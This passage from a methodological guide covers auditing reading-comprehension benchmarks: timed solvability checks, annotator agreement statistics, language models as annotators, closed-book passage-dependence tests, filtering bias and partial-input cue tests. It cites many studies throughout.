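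One in ten questions was a catch question that a quick search could answer, such as who said a particular line. Workers answered 83.8% of the catch questions correctly, compared with 48.2% of the writers' questions. This gap makes it unlikely that they missed the writers' questions for lack of effort, and their score on the catch questions shows that they knew how to search.

A separate test applied a rule that requires no understanding of the text, always choosing the option with the largest share of its words in the text. The rule scored 26.6%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Simple word overlap is therefore not enough to find the correct answers, though a more complex rule might do better.

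It's less clear that the hard questions need more reasoning. At an ordinary reading speed, a person reads about 160 words in 40 seconds, or about 4% of an average QuALITY text. If the ferry passage were inside a guidebook chapter as long as that text, item A could be reworded as "What does a visitor pay to travel for the day?" An annotator who searched for "pay" or "visitor" would find nothing useful before time ran out, and the item would count as hard. But the answer would still be one price in one sentence, which a reader with a few more minutes would find easily.

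Readers judged that hard questions needed only slightly more context than easy ones. In the untimed check, they said that 81.3% of the hard questions and 73.9% of the easy ones needed at least a long paragraph or two. They said that 26.1% of the hard questions and 21.7% of the easy ones needed at least a third of the passage. Individual readers' judgements were very inconsistent, which could have hidden part of a larger difference.

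Workers' accuracy under the time limit rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they got better at searching with practice. If all questions were equally difficult and the five workers' errors were independent, this rise would reduce the share of questions that count as hard from about 69% to about 35%. The questions varied in difficulty and the writers were learning too, so the actual effect may have been quite different. Still, an auditor who uses this test should train the readers before counting their results, and mix old and new items in every round.

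How hard a timed question is also depends on how fast the annotator reads. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes per QuALITY question. Four participants averaged 49%, while a fifth, whom they left out of their results, scored 89%. They couldn't fully rule out cheating, but thought this person was unusually good at speed-reading.

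The hard questions remain somewhat harder without a time limit. The majority answer from the three new readers was correct for 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the easy ones. That gap could come from harder reasoning, more faulty items in the hard half, or both. Readers in the main check were slightly less likely to call a hard question answerable and unambiguous (92.8% against 95.1%), so faulty items may explain some of the gap.

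The time limit is useful for research on oversight, which studies how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, for the same reason that it is a doubtful measure of reasoning. Oversight experiments need questions that have a known answer but that the human judge can't settle alone, and a long text provides them if the judge has no time to read it. Bowman and colleagues' participants, helped by an AI assistant that had the whole text, reached 77% within the five minutes, above the assistant's best result alone (67%). *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with the text and written arguments for a right and a wrong option. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, although quotations from the text did. Parrish and colleagues chose which wrong options to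 argue for from QuALITY's records of which ones had misled the timed workers or struck careful readers as the best distractor.

### Measuring agreement

If readers often disagree, either the items or the instructions are unclear. The simplest measure is the share of items on which two readers give the same answer, but some of that agreement is luck. Two people who guess among four options will agree a quarter of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

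κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share to expect if each annotator kept using the labels as often as before but assigned them to items at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing answers. It compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

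Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement that would remain after shuffling all the labels across the items.

Pang and colleagues report a median alpha of 0.71 for the answers to the reading questions. If readers used the four options equally often, two readers would choose the same option about 78% of the time at that alpha. Alpha was only 0.12 for the amount of context needed, so readers disagreed almost as much as they would have with shuffled labels. An average over thousands of these context ratings may still be informative, but one person's rating is weak evidence about a particular item. Alpha was 0.21 for the best distractor.

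Both statistics are misleading when nearly every item gets the same label, which is the normal result when annotators check a finished benchmark. For example, two annotators checked items from *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds multi-step questions so that each step is needed. They judged 50 items from one part of the benchmark and 100 from another. The table also includes an invented benchmark in which half the items are bad.

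| Items checked | Both accept | Both reject | Disagree | Agreement pₒ | Chance pₑ | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, 50 items | 25 | 24 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| REALHOP, long texts, 50 items | 49 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| REALHOP, shorter texts, 100 items | 93 | 2 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

In the long-text sample, one annotator accepted all 50 items and the other accepted 49. Chance agreement is therefore (50/50 × 49/50) + (0/50 × 1/50) = 0.98, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. Alpha is also zero. The annotators in the invented case also disagreed on just one item, but their kappa is 0.96. The long-text sample contains too few rejected items to show whether the annotators reliably recognise bad ones. Reporting only kappa would make the check look worthless, while reporting only the 98% would suggest that the annotators are reliable at this.

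The counts are more useful than alpha. Between them, the two annotators questioned seven of the 100 sampled items, but both questioned only two. A single annotator would therefore probably miss some items that another would question. A third annotator later judged all five disputed items to be correct, so these may have been false alarms. Pang and colleagues dealt with the same problem in their question about answerability by reporting how often individual readers matched the majority verdict (92.6% of the time) instead of relying on alpha. An audit could also plant defective items to measure the share of known faults that each annotator finds, which neither the counts nor the match rate shows.

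### Recent audits of finished benchmarks

Most recent benchmarks use people for a small check at the end. The makers of *WorkSurface-Bench* had three annotators review the same 200 of its 1,151 office tasks, chosen to cover all the kinds of task. The annotators judged six things about each item:

- whether the wording was natural
- whether the question was answerable
- whether the reference answer was correct
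- whether it asked one unambiguous question
- whether it needed every source listed for it
- whether it was free of cues that gave the answer away

All 200 questions passed on every criterion by majority vote, and 192 passed unanimously. Agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 98.7% on naturalness to 100% on whether the question was unambiguous and needed all its sources.

Tao and colleagues accepted all 50 long-text items and 98 of the other 100 after a third annotator ruled on disagreements. In the two faulty items, a pronoun referred to the wrong person, which broke the chain of evidence. The full set of long-text items could still have a defect rate of nearly 6%, since a sample of 50 might contain no faulty items by chance.

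*MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, divided 150 items efficiently among six annotators. Each annotator judged 50 items, each item had two annotators, and each possible pair of annotators shared exactly ten items. A careless annotator would then disagree unusually often with all five colleagues, which is much easier to notice than poor agreement within one fixed pair. Both annotators approved 149 of the 150 items on all three questions they were asked.

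Pass rates this high have two likely causes besides good items. These annotators were sampling benchmarks that had already gone through other checks, whereas QuALITY's readers were filtering new questions. They also saw the reference answer, and the *MisleadQA* annotators even saw which wrong option was meant to mislead the models. They confirmed that the evidence supported the given answer, but nobody tested whether a reader would reach that answer unaided. An auditor with money for only 100 or 200 items would learn more by having people solve them first and judge the reference answer afterwards.

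### Using models as annotators

Language models can read thousands of items for the price of a few hours of human work, so benchmark makers increasingly use them for this step. Whether a model can replace a person depends on the task, and there are statistical tests for this. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Calderon, Reichart and Dror leave out one human annotator at a time and check whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as well as that person did. The model may replace human annotators if it passes for at least half of them. The test requires the same people to label all the items, which is unusual in crowdsourced work.

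Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their test needs at least three human labels per item and works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the model's label.
3. Calculate alpha for the all-human labels and for the mixed labels.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, using its labels increases disagreement by less than 10%.

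If three people disagree at a level of 0.40 (an alpha of 0.60), the mixed group may disagree at up to 0.44. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35.3%), or 95 (47.3%) if each model used its best prompt. Results varied greatly by dataset. For example, all the models passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion. About 100 items were often enough to decide whether a model passed, so an auditor can run the test before handing over the rest of the work.

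This test is hard to apply to a solvability check. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when human alpha is below 0.2, because a model that labels at random can pass when people barely agree. When annotators label items "sound" or "defective", alpha can fall to zero just because nearly all items are sound, as in the long-text sample above. The test works better on the readers' answers, where alpha was 0.71 in QuALITY, but a model that answers sound questions as people do may still fail to notice the defective ones.

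Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found that models can agree closely with human judgements of grammar and still miss most of the disputed items. Each item is a pair of sentences, one labelled acceptable and the other unacceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs, and 12 people had judged each of 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. The check was meant to find disputed pairs, where no more than half of the people chose the sentence labelled acceptable. On the English pairs, three recent models agreed with the human majority 93.7–95.3% of the time, slightly more than a panel of five people (93.4%). Yet they flagged only 9–20% of the disputed pairs, while a single person flagged 47%. The models nearly always chose the sentence labelled acceptable, which produces high agreement because most labels are right.

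Changing the instructions didn't solve the problem. When the models rated each sentence separately, they caught 38–52% of the disputed English pairs but also flagged many good ones. When Tang and Qu showed the models each pair's label and asked whether native speakers would agree with it, the models caught 28–40%. Three people did better than every model on both datasets, on a score that combines missed pairs with false alarms. The English result is uncertain because only 19 English pairs were disputed.

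The false alarms did more damage than random deletions would have. Among pairs that people supported, ten small open models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on those the main model filter had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting every flagged pair raised the models' average score by 5.6 points, whereas deleting the same number of random pairs left it unchanged. A Dutch dataset showed the same pattern, with a rise of 1.6 points over random deletion. The filter was removing sound items that people get right and models get wrong, which are the items a benchmark most needs. The models' ranking hardly changed, so someone who looks only at the ranking wouldn't notice the effect.

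Model annotators may do better on reading questions than on judgments of what sounds natural, because pointing to a sentence in the passage can often settle a dispute. But Tang and Qu suspect that the filter and the tested models share preferences because they learned from similar text, and if so, reading questions could be affected too. The evidence in *WorkSurface-Bench* leaves this possibility open. The benchmark used automatic checks and three model reviewers to reduce 2,000 candidate tasks to 1,151, and people then audited only tasks that had survived. The perfect human result shows that the surviving tasks are good, but not how many of the other 849 were sound tasks that the models found difficult.

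Agreement between several models doesn't remove the concern. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of model judges, notes that they tend to agree with one another more than people do and have biases of their own. Hu and colleagues warn that models from different companies may share a bias, and that their agreement can't replace human ratings.

Models are nevertheless good at finding some faults that people miss. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models compare the instructions, reference solutions and scoring programs of tasks for AI agents. On a set of scientific tasks that experts had already reviewed several times, the models found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors then confirmed. In one, the reference solution used a different data file from the one named in the instructions. On 50 biology tasks, five models together found 83.3% of the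 24 faults that experts had identified independently, for less than $15. People find such mismatches tedious to look for but easy to verify once pointed out. Tu and colleagues didn't establish how many of the models' other warnings were false, and they still send every finding to an expert.

As with the evidence checks, annotators should read the items a model flags before any are deleted. They should also solve a random sample of the items the model accepted, to estimate how many defects it missed. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 items and annotators confirm that 30 of them are defective. They then solve 200 of the 900 accepted items and find 4 more defects, which suggests about 18 among all 900. The model would have found 30 of roughly 48 defective items, or a little over 60%.

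## Testing whether items can be answered without the text

Item C, the question about high winds, would pass a solvability check because every reader who has the ferry passage answers it correctly. We have to ask the question without the passage to see that nobody needs it. Education researchers have tested people this way since the 1930s, as Liang (2019) recounts in *Passage Dependence of Multiple-Choice Items in Reading Comprehension*, and their disagreements about the results also apply to language models.

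### Reading tests for people

In *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave college undergraduates SAT reading questions without the passages. The students scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard for ordinary test takers were also hard for these students. Katz and colleagues concluded that the reading task substantially measures things other than reading comprehension.

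In 1994, Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin of the Educational Testing Service, which wrote the SAT, argued that Katz and colleagues had exaggerated the role of factors outside the passage. They described reading items by 65 features, 46 of the passage and 19 of the question, and calculated how well the features predicted an item's difficulty. Passage features explained much of the variation, sometimes more than half, and question features explained little. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, the 1995 reply, notes that their analysis assumes the question features measure those outside factors.

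That assumption looks weak. People can guess item C from what they know about boats, which a list of the question's features wouldn't record. Difficulty is also separate from guessability. The passage may determine how hard an item is for people who read it, even if people who haven't read it do better than chance.

Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, gave verbally able students at eight secondary schools a set of questions without the passages, then asked what strategies they had used to answer them. The students most often chose answers that were consistent with the other questions, or worked out the missing passage's theme from all the questions and options together. These strategies were also the most likely to produce correct answers.

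Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that when people see more questions about the same missing passage, they guess a larger share correctly, and the correlation between an item's results with and without the passage rises. Freedle and Kostin argue that people look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, so the two tasks draw on a similar skill, and that the SAT is probably still a valid reading test.

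This defence works better for the SAT than for a model benchmark. If a test exists to rank students by verbal ability, a skill that helps with or without the passage can reasonably count towards the score. But developers often cite a benchmark score as evidence that a model used a document. Correct answers that the model could have given without the document don't support that claim, even if they required verbal skill.

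The studies of strategy also give a practical reason to show the guesser one item at a time. Suppose the ferry passage came with a fifth question, "What can passengers on the 7:40 boat see when they arrive at 8:15?" Anyone who saw it alongside item B would know the answer to item B. Säuberli and Clematide guarded against a similar leak in their study of German reading items. Several writers had written questions on the same text, so each guesser saw only one writer's items. If a benchmark puts all the questions about a passage into one prompt, the auditor should also run that combined prompt without the text, since the tested models can combine clues from different questions.

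Some kinds of question are easier to answer without the passage than others. Liang gave reading items from a provincial English exam to 343 students at two schools in Guangzhou, with and without the passages. Factual questions depended on the passage more than inference questions did. Questions about the main idea or the meaning of a word in context depended on it least.

Education researchers have also devised indices that rank items by how much they depend on the passage. In *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items*, Hastings (1983) compared three of them, named after Pyrczak, Tuinman, and Hanna and Oaster, with a fourth based on maximum likelihood. All four ranked the 60 items of a school reading test in nearly the same order, so Hastings used the simplest, Pyrczak's, for most of the analysis. An auditor deciding which items to examine first can likewise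 use a simple index.

The number of guessers matters more. Hastings had 71 fifth-grade pupils answer without the passages. If the true rate of correct guesses on an item is 25%, the rate in a sample of 71 will typically be off by about five percentage points, and sometimes by ten. Few benchmark makers could afford 71 human guessers per item. *Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* proposes a language model as a crude substitute and tries it on 79 items about 12 passages from PIRLS, an international reading test for children of about ten. It argues that the check is now easy enough to become routine.

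A model's guesses may not show what a ten-year-old could guess, because the model has far more background knowledge. This objection doesn't apply when the readers being tested are also models.

### From trained readers to closed-book runs

Kaushik and Lipton tested models without passages in 2018, before models came with much general knowledge. They trained standard reading models on corrupted versions of each benchmark. In one version, they replaced the passage with gibberish that had the possible answers scattered through it. In another, they kept the passages but shuffled the questions.

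In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing word in the next one, choosing from ten candidates. One model filled in missing verbs correctly 55.7% of the time without the story and 52.5% of the time with it. A stronger model identified missing names 50.6% of the time without the story, five times the chance level, and 74.9% of the time with it. SQuAD questions, whose answers are phrases from the passage, were much harder to answer without the text. A model given only the question had an F1 score of 4.0, compared with 79.1 for the full model.

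Those SQuAD figures are weak evidence of how guessable the questions are today. The 2018 model had to pick a phrase out of gibberish and had learned mainly from the benchmark's own training questions, whereas a current model can write an answer from memory. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) notes that world knowledge alone is enough to answer many questions in multiple-choice reading datasets. Training a model on questions without their passages is still a good way to find regularities in how people wrote the questions, but it doesn't measure what a model has already learned from broad training data.

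Säuberli and Clematide compared people and models on the same test. Some items came from German lessons based on simplified news articles, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 wrote others on the same articles. For ten articles, six native speakers judged each answer option true or false, first without the text and then with it. The two models did the same for 50 articles. The table gives text informativity, which can be at most about 0.5 for true/false judgements. The ranges are 95% intervals.

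| Who wrote the items | People as test takers | GPT-4 as test taker | Llama 2 as test taker |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.294 (0.220–0.367) | 0.267 (0.219–0.316) | 0.216 (0.161–0.272) |
| GPT-4 | 0.259 (0.193–0.328) | 0.227 (0.187–0.269) | 0.253 (0.204–0.302) |
| Llama 2 | 0.187 (0.115–0.262) | 0.129 (0.082–0.178) | 0.160 (0.109–0.213) |

Llama 2's items were the least informative for all three test takers (people, GPT-4 and Llama 2). The human-written items ranked highest for people and GPT-4, while GPT-4's items ranked highest for Llama 2. The intervals for those two sets overlap for every test taker, so the study doesn't show which set is better.

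GPT-4 was more accurate than the people both with and without the text. These two advantages largely cancel in the subtraction, so its column looks like the human one. But an auditor who used only the closed-book result would label more items guessable with GPT-4 than with people. GPT-4 also couldn't predict which items a particular person would guess. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.185 between its guesses and a person's, and 0.136 between two people's. Both figures are rough because each person guessed on only a third of the items.

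A small difference between accuracy with and without the text can mean that readers guess well without it or that they do badly with it, so an audit should report both accuracies as well as the difference. When people failed an item with the text, the most common reason was a wrong reference answer. This happened most often in Llama 2's items, because the model sometimes wrote three false options and labelled one of them true. The unclear options paraphrased the text so loosely that readers could disagree about whether the meaning was the same. Where the text lacked the evidence, readers often needed outside knowledge to decide. Removing guessable items would not fix any of these faults, because they are unrelated to guessing.

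The items that people found hard to guess often asked about the text itself, for example "What does the text say about …?", and had several plausible options. This suggests a way to repair item C, whose wrong options are silly. The question writer could replace them with other sensible reasons to cancel a sailing, such as damage to the pier, poor visibility or the cost of extra fuel. Someone guessing would then have no way to tell which of the four believable reasons the passage gives.

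### Running the test on current models

A closed-book run is cheap enough to repeat many times, and a single run is hard to interpret. The following procedure gives an auditor enough information to judge individual items:

1. Use at least three models from different companies. Include the strongest one available, and at least one that will play no part in deciding which items to remove.
2. Send each question on its own with its options. Leave out the passage, its title, the file name and any other questions about it.
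3. Shuffle the options before every run, and run each model about ten times with its sampling set so that answers can vary.
4. Ask in two ways. In half the runs, let the model reply that it can't tell. In the other half, require it to choose an answer.
5. Save the chosen answer every time, including the wrong ones, along with the model version and the date.
6. Compare the benchmark's overall score with chance, then look at the items that models answer correctly again and again.

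Shuffling the options matters because a model may favour one for reasons unrelated to its content. If most correct answers in a benchmark are option B, a model that always prefers B will get most items right regardless of what they ask. Säuberli and Clematide had a similar problem with Llama 2, which was so biased towards "true" that they counted a blind reply as "true" only if that word received at least 98.5% of the combined probability of "true" and "false".

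To interpret the overall score, the auditor needs to know how much it could vary by luck. With N items and a chance level of c, the standard error of a pure guesser's score is √(c(1 − c)/N). For 400 four-option items, that is about 2.2 percentage points, so a guesser will usually score between 21% and 29%. A closed-book score of 35% is therefore a sign of a problem, but 27% is not. Even a score within the guessing range can include a few dozen items that every model can answer without the text, so the auditor also checks items one by one.

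### Why to ask for a guess

Many models decline to answer when the text is missing, especially if the prompt tells them to rely on it, and an auditor can easily mistake this for ignorance. To distinguish the two, Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *From Crawled to Published*, asked GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, four sets of questions twice. They first used their normal prompt with the text left out. This prompt told the model to use only the supplied text, and to say so if the text didn't contain the answer. They then used a prompt that told the model to answer from its own knowledge.

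| Questions | Told to rely on the (missing) text | Told to answer from memory | With retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts from company filings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Comparisons between companies | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| HotpotQA, based on Wikipedia | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| BrowseComp+, obscure web puzzles | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The model could answer two-thirds of the HotpotQA questions from memory, and the retrieved text added only 19 points. The model scored zero on all four sets in the first column of results because it followed its instructions, so those zeros aren't evidence that the sets depend completely on the text.

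Even the 0.67 may be too low, because the second prompt still allowed the model to reply "I don't know". Comparison questions, such as which of several named companies had the highest revenue, list the possible answers. They typically involve about three companies, so a random guess would be right about a third of the time. The model scored only 0.06 on them, which suggests that it usually declined to answer. The questions are easier to guess than that score implies. When Chen and colleagues supplied text, 17 of the 50 comparison questions got correct answers although some of the evidence was missing, and in five of those cases the correct company appeared nowhere in the text.

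The chance level for an open question can be well above zero if the question names its candidate answers or asks for a yes or no. The auditor should count the possible answers and treat such a question like a multiple-choice item.

Asking both ways separates two kinds of guessable item. If a model gives the right answer when it is free to decline, it probably has learned the fact or is confident in its answer. If it is right only when it has to choose, it may be ruling out weak options, following a cue in their wording (the subject of the next section) or guessing correctly by chance. Repeated runs help to distinguish chance from the other two explanations.

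*RECON*, the benchmark on long case files, used only the permissive version. Its three models answered without the files and were told to abstain unless they were confident. *RECON* removed a question if at least two of the three got it right, counting abstentions as wrong answers. This removed 190 of the 1,604 questions, or 11.8%. Letting models abstain makes it less likely that good items are removed because of lucky guesses, but it also leaves in items that a model could have guessed if it had to answer.

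The makers call this a contamination filter, meaning that it removes questions that models can answer from their training data. But a program invented the case files, so those cases can't have been in the training data. The 190 correct answers must have come from luck, general plausibility or clues in the questions. For instance, common sense may be enough to answer a question that lists several events and asks for their order.

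### Interpreting low scores and small differences

The opposite result, a closed-book score near zero, is most convincing when models do well with the text. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, a set of 1,899 tasks whose context documents experts invented, altered or took from obscure sources. GPT-5.1 scored 23.7% with the documents, the best of the ten models tested, but solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without them. Nearly all of its successes therefore depended on the documents.

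GPT-5.1 failed the other three-quarters of the tasks even with the documents, so the same run gives little evidence of whether those tasks depend on the text. A task that is too hard for the model will look text-dependent even if it isn't. As models improve, the test will become informative for more of these tasks, and some may turn out not to need the documents.

Strict scoring has a similar effect. *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses everyday material such as bank statements, grades each task against a list of criteria. GPT-5.4's score fell from 19.3% to 1.7% without the context. A model that met most of a task's criteria from general knowledge would still fail the task, so partial success could be common even with a score of 1.7%. An auditor can check for this by counting the criteria that each closed-book answer meets.

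*AutoformBench* (2026) tests models on proving results from mathematics textbooks in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Removing the textbook made hardly any difference. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 of 341 tasks with it and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without it. Both models opened the textbook in more than 93% of the runs where they had it, so a record of a model opening a document is poor evidence that the document helped.

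A formal proof is correct whether or not the model read the textbook, so the nearly equal totals with and without it are a problem only if someone cites the score as evidence of reading. The totals also hide differences between tasks. Some runs with the textbook benefited from the way it broke up a proof, while some runs without it found shorter proofs that suited Lean better. Comparing the two conditions task by task would show how many results changed in each direction.

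### How many good items a filter removes by luck

Benchmark makers often delete every item that a model answers correctly without the text. If the items have four options and the model is guessing, this deletes a quarter of the good ones. The usual remedy is to require several correct answers. Three independent guesses are all correct on only 1.6% of good items, while the chance that at least two of them are correct is:

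3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64 ≈ 15.6%

A stricter rule removes fewer good items but misses more that should be removed. The table shows how often each rule removes three kinds of item: one where the model can only guess at random, one where general knowledge rules out two of the four options, and one that the model nearly always answers correctly without the text.

| An item is removed if the answer is correct in | No information (25% correct) | Two options ruled out (50%) | Nearly always known (90%) |
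|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 25.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| At least two of three | 15.6% | 50.0% | 97.2% |
| All three | 1.6% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| At least six of ten | 2.0% | 37.7% | 99.8% |

The three-of-three rule discards few good items but keeps more than a quarter of those the model nearly always answers correctly without the text. The six-of-ten rule discards about as few good items and catches almost all of the bad ones. No rule here works well for the middle column, where a correct guess is only somewhat more likely than chance. Those items need more runs, or a person to rewrite the weak options.

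The rate of correct guesses depends on the number of options. *RECON*'s single-answer questions have six options, so at least two of three models guessing at random would be right on 7.4% of items. If its models had guessed every time, the filter would have removed about 29 of those 392 questions by chance. The models could also abstain, so the actual number removed by chance will have been lower.

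All these percentages assume that models guess independently, which they don't. Models learn from similar text and tend to find the same options plausible. Asked for the ferry fare without the passage, several might avoid the cheapest and most expensive options and choose 14 crowns. Suppose three models make the same guess on half of the text-dependent items and guess independently on the rest. The three-of-three rule would then wrongly remove 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 1.6%, or about 13%, which is more than eight times the figure for independent guesses. Ten runs of a single model are even less independent, because shuffling the options removes a preference for a position but not a preference for 14 crowns.

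The saved wrong answers can be used to estimate how many good items the models answered correctly only because they shared a lucky guess. If models with no information favour the same option, that option should be right about a quarter of the time and wrong about three-quarters of the time. Suppose that, on a benchmark of 1,000 items, all three models agree on the same wrong option for 120 items and on the right option for 200. About 40 of the 200, a third of 120, could then be good items that the models guessed correctly. This estimate assumes that the wrong options are as tempting as the right one, which is rarely quite true. The 120 items are worth reading in any case, because models also agree on a "wrong" option when the reference answer is incorrect.

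Filtering can also change the mix of questions. Liang's students found inferential questions easier to guess than factual ones, and if models do too, a closed-book filter will remove more questions like item C than like item A. The remaining questions would depend more on the text but require less inference. An auditor should count each type of question before and after filtering, and consider repairing guessable inferential questions before deleting them.

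### What filtering does to later scores

Models used to filter a benchmark score lower on it afterwards than they should. Suppose a model works out the answer from the text for 600 of 1,000 four-option items and guesses on the other 400. It will score about 70%, because about a quarter of its guesses will be right. If the benchmark's makers delete every item the model answered correctly in one closed-book run, lucky guesses will remove about 150 of the 600 and 100 of the 400. That leaves 450 items it can work out from the text and 300 it can't. If it makes the same guesses with the text as without it, it will get all 300 wrong, because the items it guessed correctly are gone. Its score falls to 450 out of 750, or 60%.

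An equally capable model that took no part in the filtering would make different guesses and still score about 70%. The ten-point gap between the two models would come entirely from the filter. The gap shrinks if several models must agree before an item is removed, or if the models rarely guess, but it always puts the filtering models at a disadvantage.

The closed-book score on the items left after filtering has the same bias, but more strongly. *RECON* reports 5.7% accuracy without the case files on the 1,414 remaining questions, and describes its closed-book scores as a "downward-biased floor by construction", because the same models had mostly failed these questions. The best system that read the case files as text reached 22.4%. A model that had no part in the filtering would give a fairer estimate of how guessable the questions are, which is why the procedure above keeps one model out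 of the filtering.

A filter's results also go out of date, because they only show which questions certain models couldn't answer at the time. Later models train on more text, which may include the source documents, articles about the same events, or the benchmark itself with its answers. This can happen quickly with the German items, because their source texts are news articles. A model trained a year after an election can easily answer questions about it that a model trained the month before would struggle to guess. Each new model tested on the benchmark therefore needs its own closed-book run.

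Labelling guessable items is often better than deleting them. If a benchmark keeps every item and records which models answered it without the text, readers can recalculate the scores as models change. Kaushik and Lipton recommended in 2018 that papers reporting progress on a reading benchmark also give scores with the passage or the question left out.

Khudov (2026), in *OenoBench*, took this approach with 3,266 multiple-choice questions about wine, each written from a sourced fact. In a sample of 50 questions, a panel of three models judged about 83% solvable without the source, while humans judged about 12% solvable. Khudov concluded that the panel overstates how many answers leak, and labeled the 1,601 flagged questions rather than removing them.

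The questions have four options, so a person who guessed at every one would get about 25% right. The 12% figure must therefore leave out lucky guesses, and probably counts the questions the reviewer felt able to answer. The models may also know more about wine than the reviewers did. A benchmark for models has to be hard for models to guess, so the panel's figure is the relevant one for that purpose, even if a wine expert finds the questions difficult.

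The 16 model configurations that Khudov tested scored an average of 32.6 percentage points higher on the flagged questions than on the rest. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the panel flagged questions that models can answer and its members came from the same families as some of the tested models. But the gap was at least 26.6 points for all 16, including models from companies that weren't on the panel, so the flagged questions are easier for models in general. A single score for the whole benchmark would average over that difference, and two models could rank differently on the flagged questions than on the rest.

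## Finding cues in the question and the answer options

A closed-book run shows that a model can answer an item without the text, but not how. The repair depends on the reason. If the model remembers the fact, better wrong options won't help, and the item needs a different question or a text the model hasn't seen. If a carelessly written option reveals the answer, a writer can fix it in a few minutes.

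### Testing parts of an item

An auditor can narrow down the reason by giving a model only part of the item. Researchers call this a partial-input test.

| What the model gets | What a correct answer suggests |
|---|---|
| Question only, answered in the model's own words | The model remembers the answer or can work it out from general knowledge |
| Options only | The right option stands out, or the model can guess what the question was |
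| Question and options | Either of the above, or the question rules out some of the options |
| Text and options, but no question | The text supports the right option more clearly than the others |

A model given only the question from item C would probably answer that high winds make the crossing dangerous. General knowledge is therefore enough to answer the item, whatever its options are. Suppose the options for item A were "9 crowns", "14 crowns, valid until the last boat", "21 crowns" and "30 crowns". A model given only the question couldn't name the fare, but one given only the options might pick the longest, because writers often add detail to the correct answer to make it exact.

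Some cues are easy to find without a language model. An auditor can write a short program that always picks the longest option, or the one that shares the most words with the question, and compare its score with chance. Pang and colleagues tried a word-overlap rule of this kind on QuALITY. It helps to score each writer's items separately, because an average across writers can hide one writer's habit.

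### From sentence pairs to answer options

Partial-input tests became well known through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, false or neither. Crowdworkers had written the hypotheses for the largest datasets. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67.0% of the pairs in the SNLI dataset correctly, whereas guessing would get about a third right. They suspected that the writing task led workers to form habits. For example, a worker who needs a true hypothesis can make the premise vaguer, replacing a woman talking to two men on a loading dock with "at least three people". In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak and colleagues (2018) tested a hypothesis-only classifier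 on ten datasets. On six of them, it clearly beat always choosing the most common label.

Having a model write the hypotheses doesn't remove the cues. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

Multiple-choice benchmarks have similar problems. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models the answer options from three benchmarks without the questions. The benchmarks were ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a short description). In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the models did clearly better than always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest gain, 33 percentage points, was on HellaSwag, where people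 wrote the right endings and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a model could tell them apart by style alone.

Balepur and colleagues then tested three explanations:

- **Memorised answers.** They kept the question but made the four options identical, left them blank or removed them, and asked for the letter of the correct answer. Only a model that had memorised the letter could do this, and the models almost never beat the baseline.
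- **Cues in single options.** They had the models judge each option true or false by itself. On ARC and MMLU, this worked less well than showing all four together, so the models were probably comparing the options.
- **Guessing the question.** They had the models write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as the options-only prompt. They checked 43 successful ARC cases by hand, and in 42% of them the model's question meant the same as the original.

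### Is options-only success a flaw?

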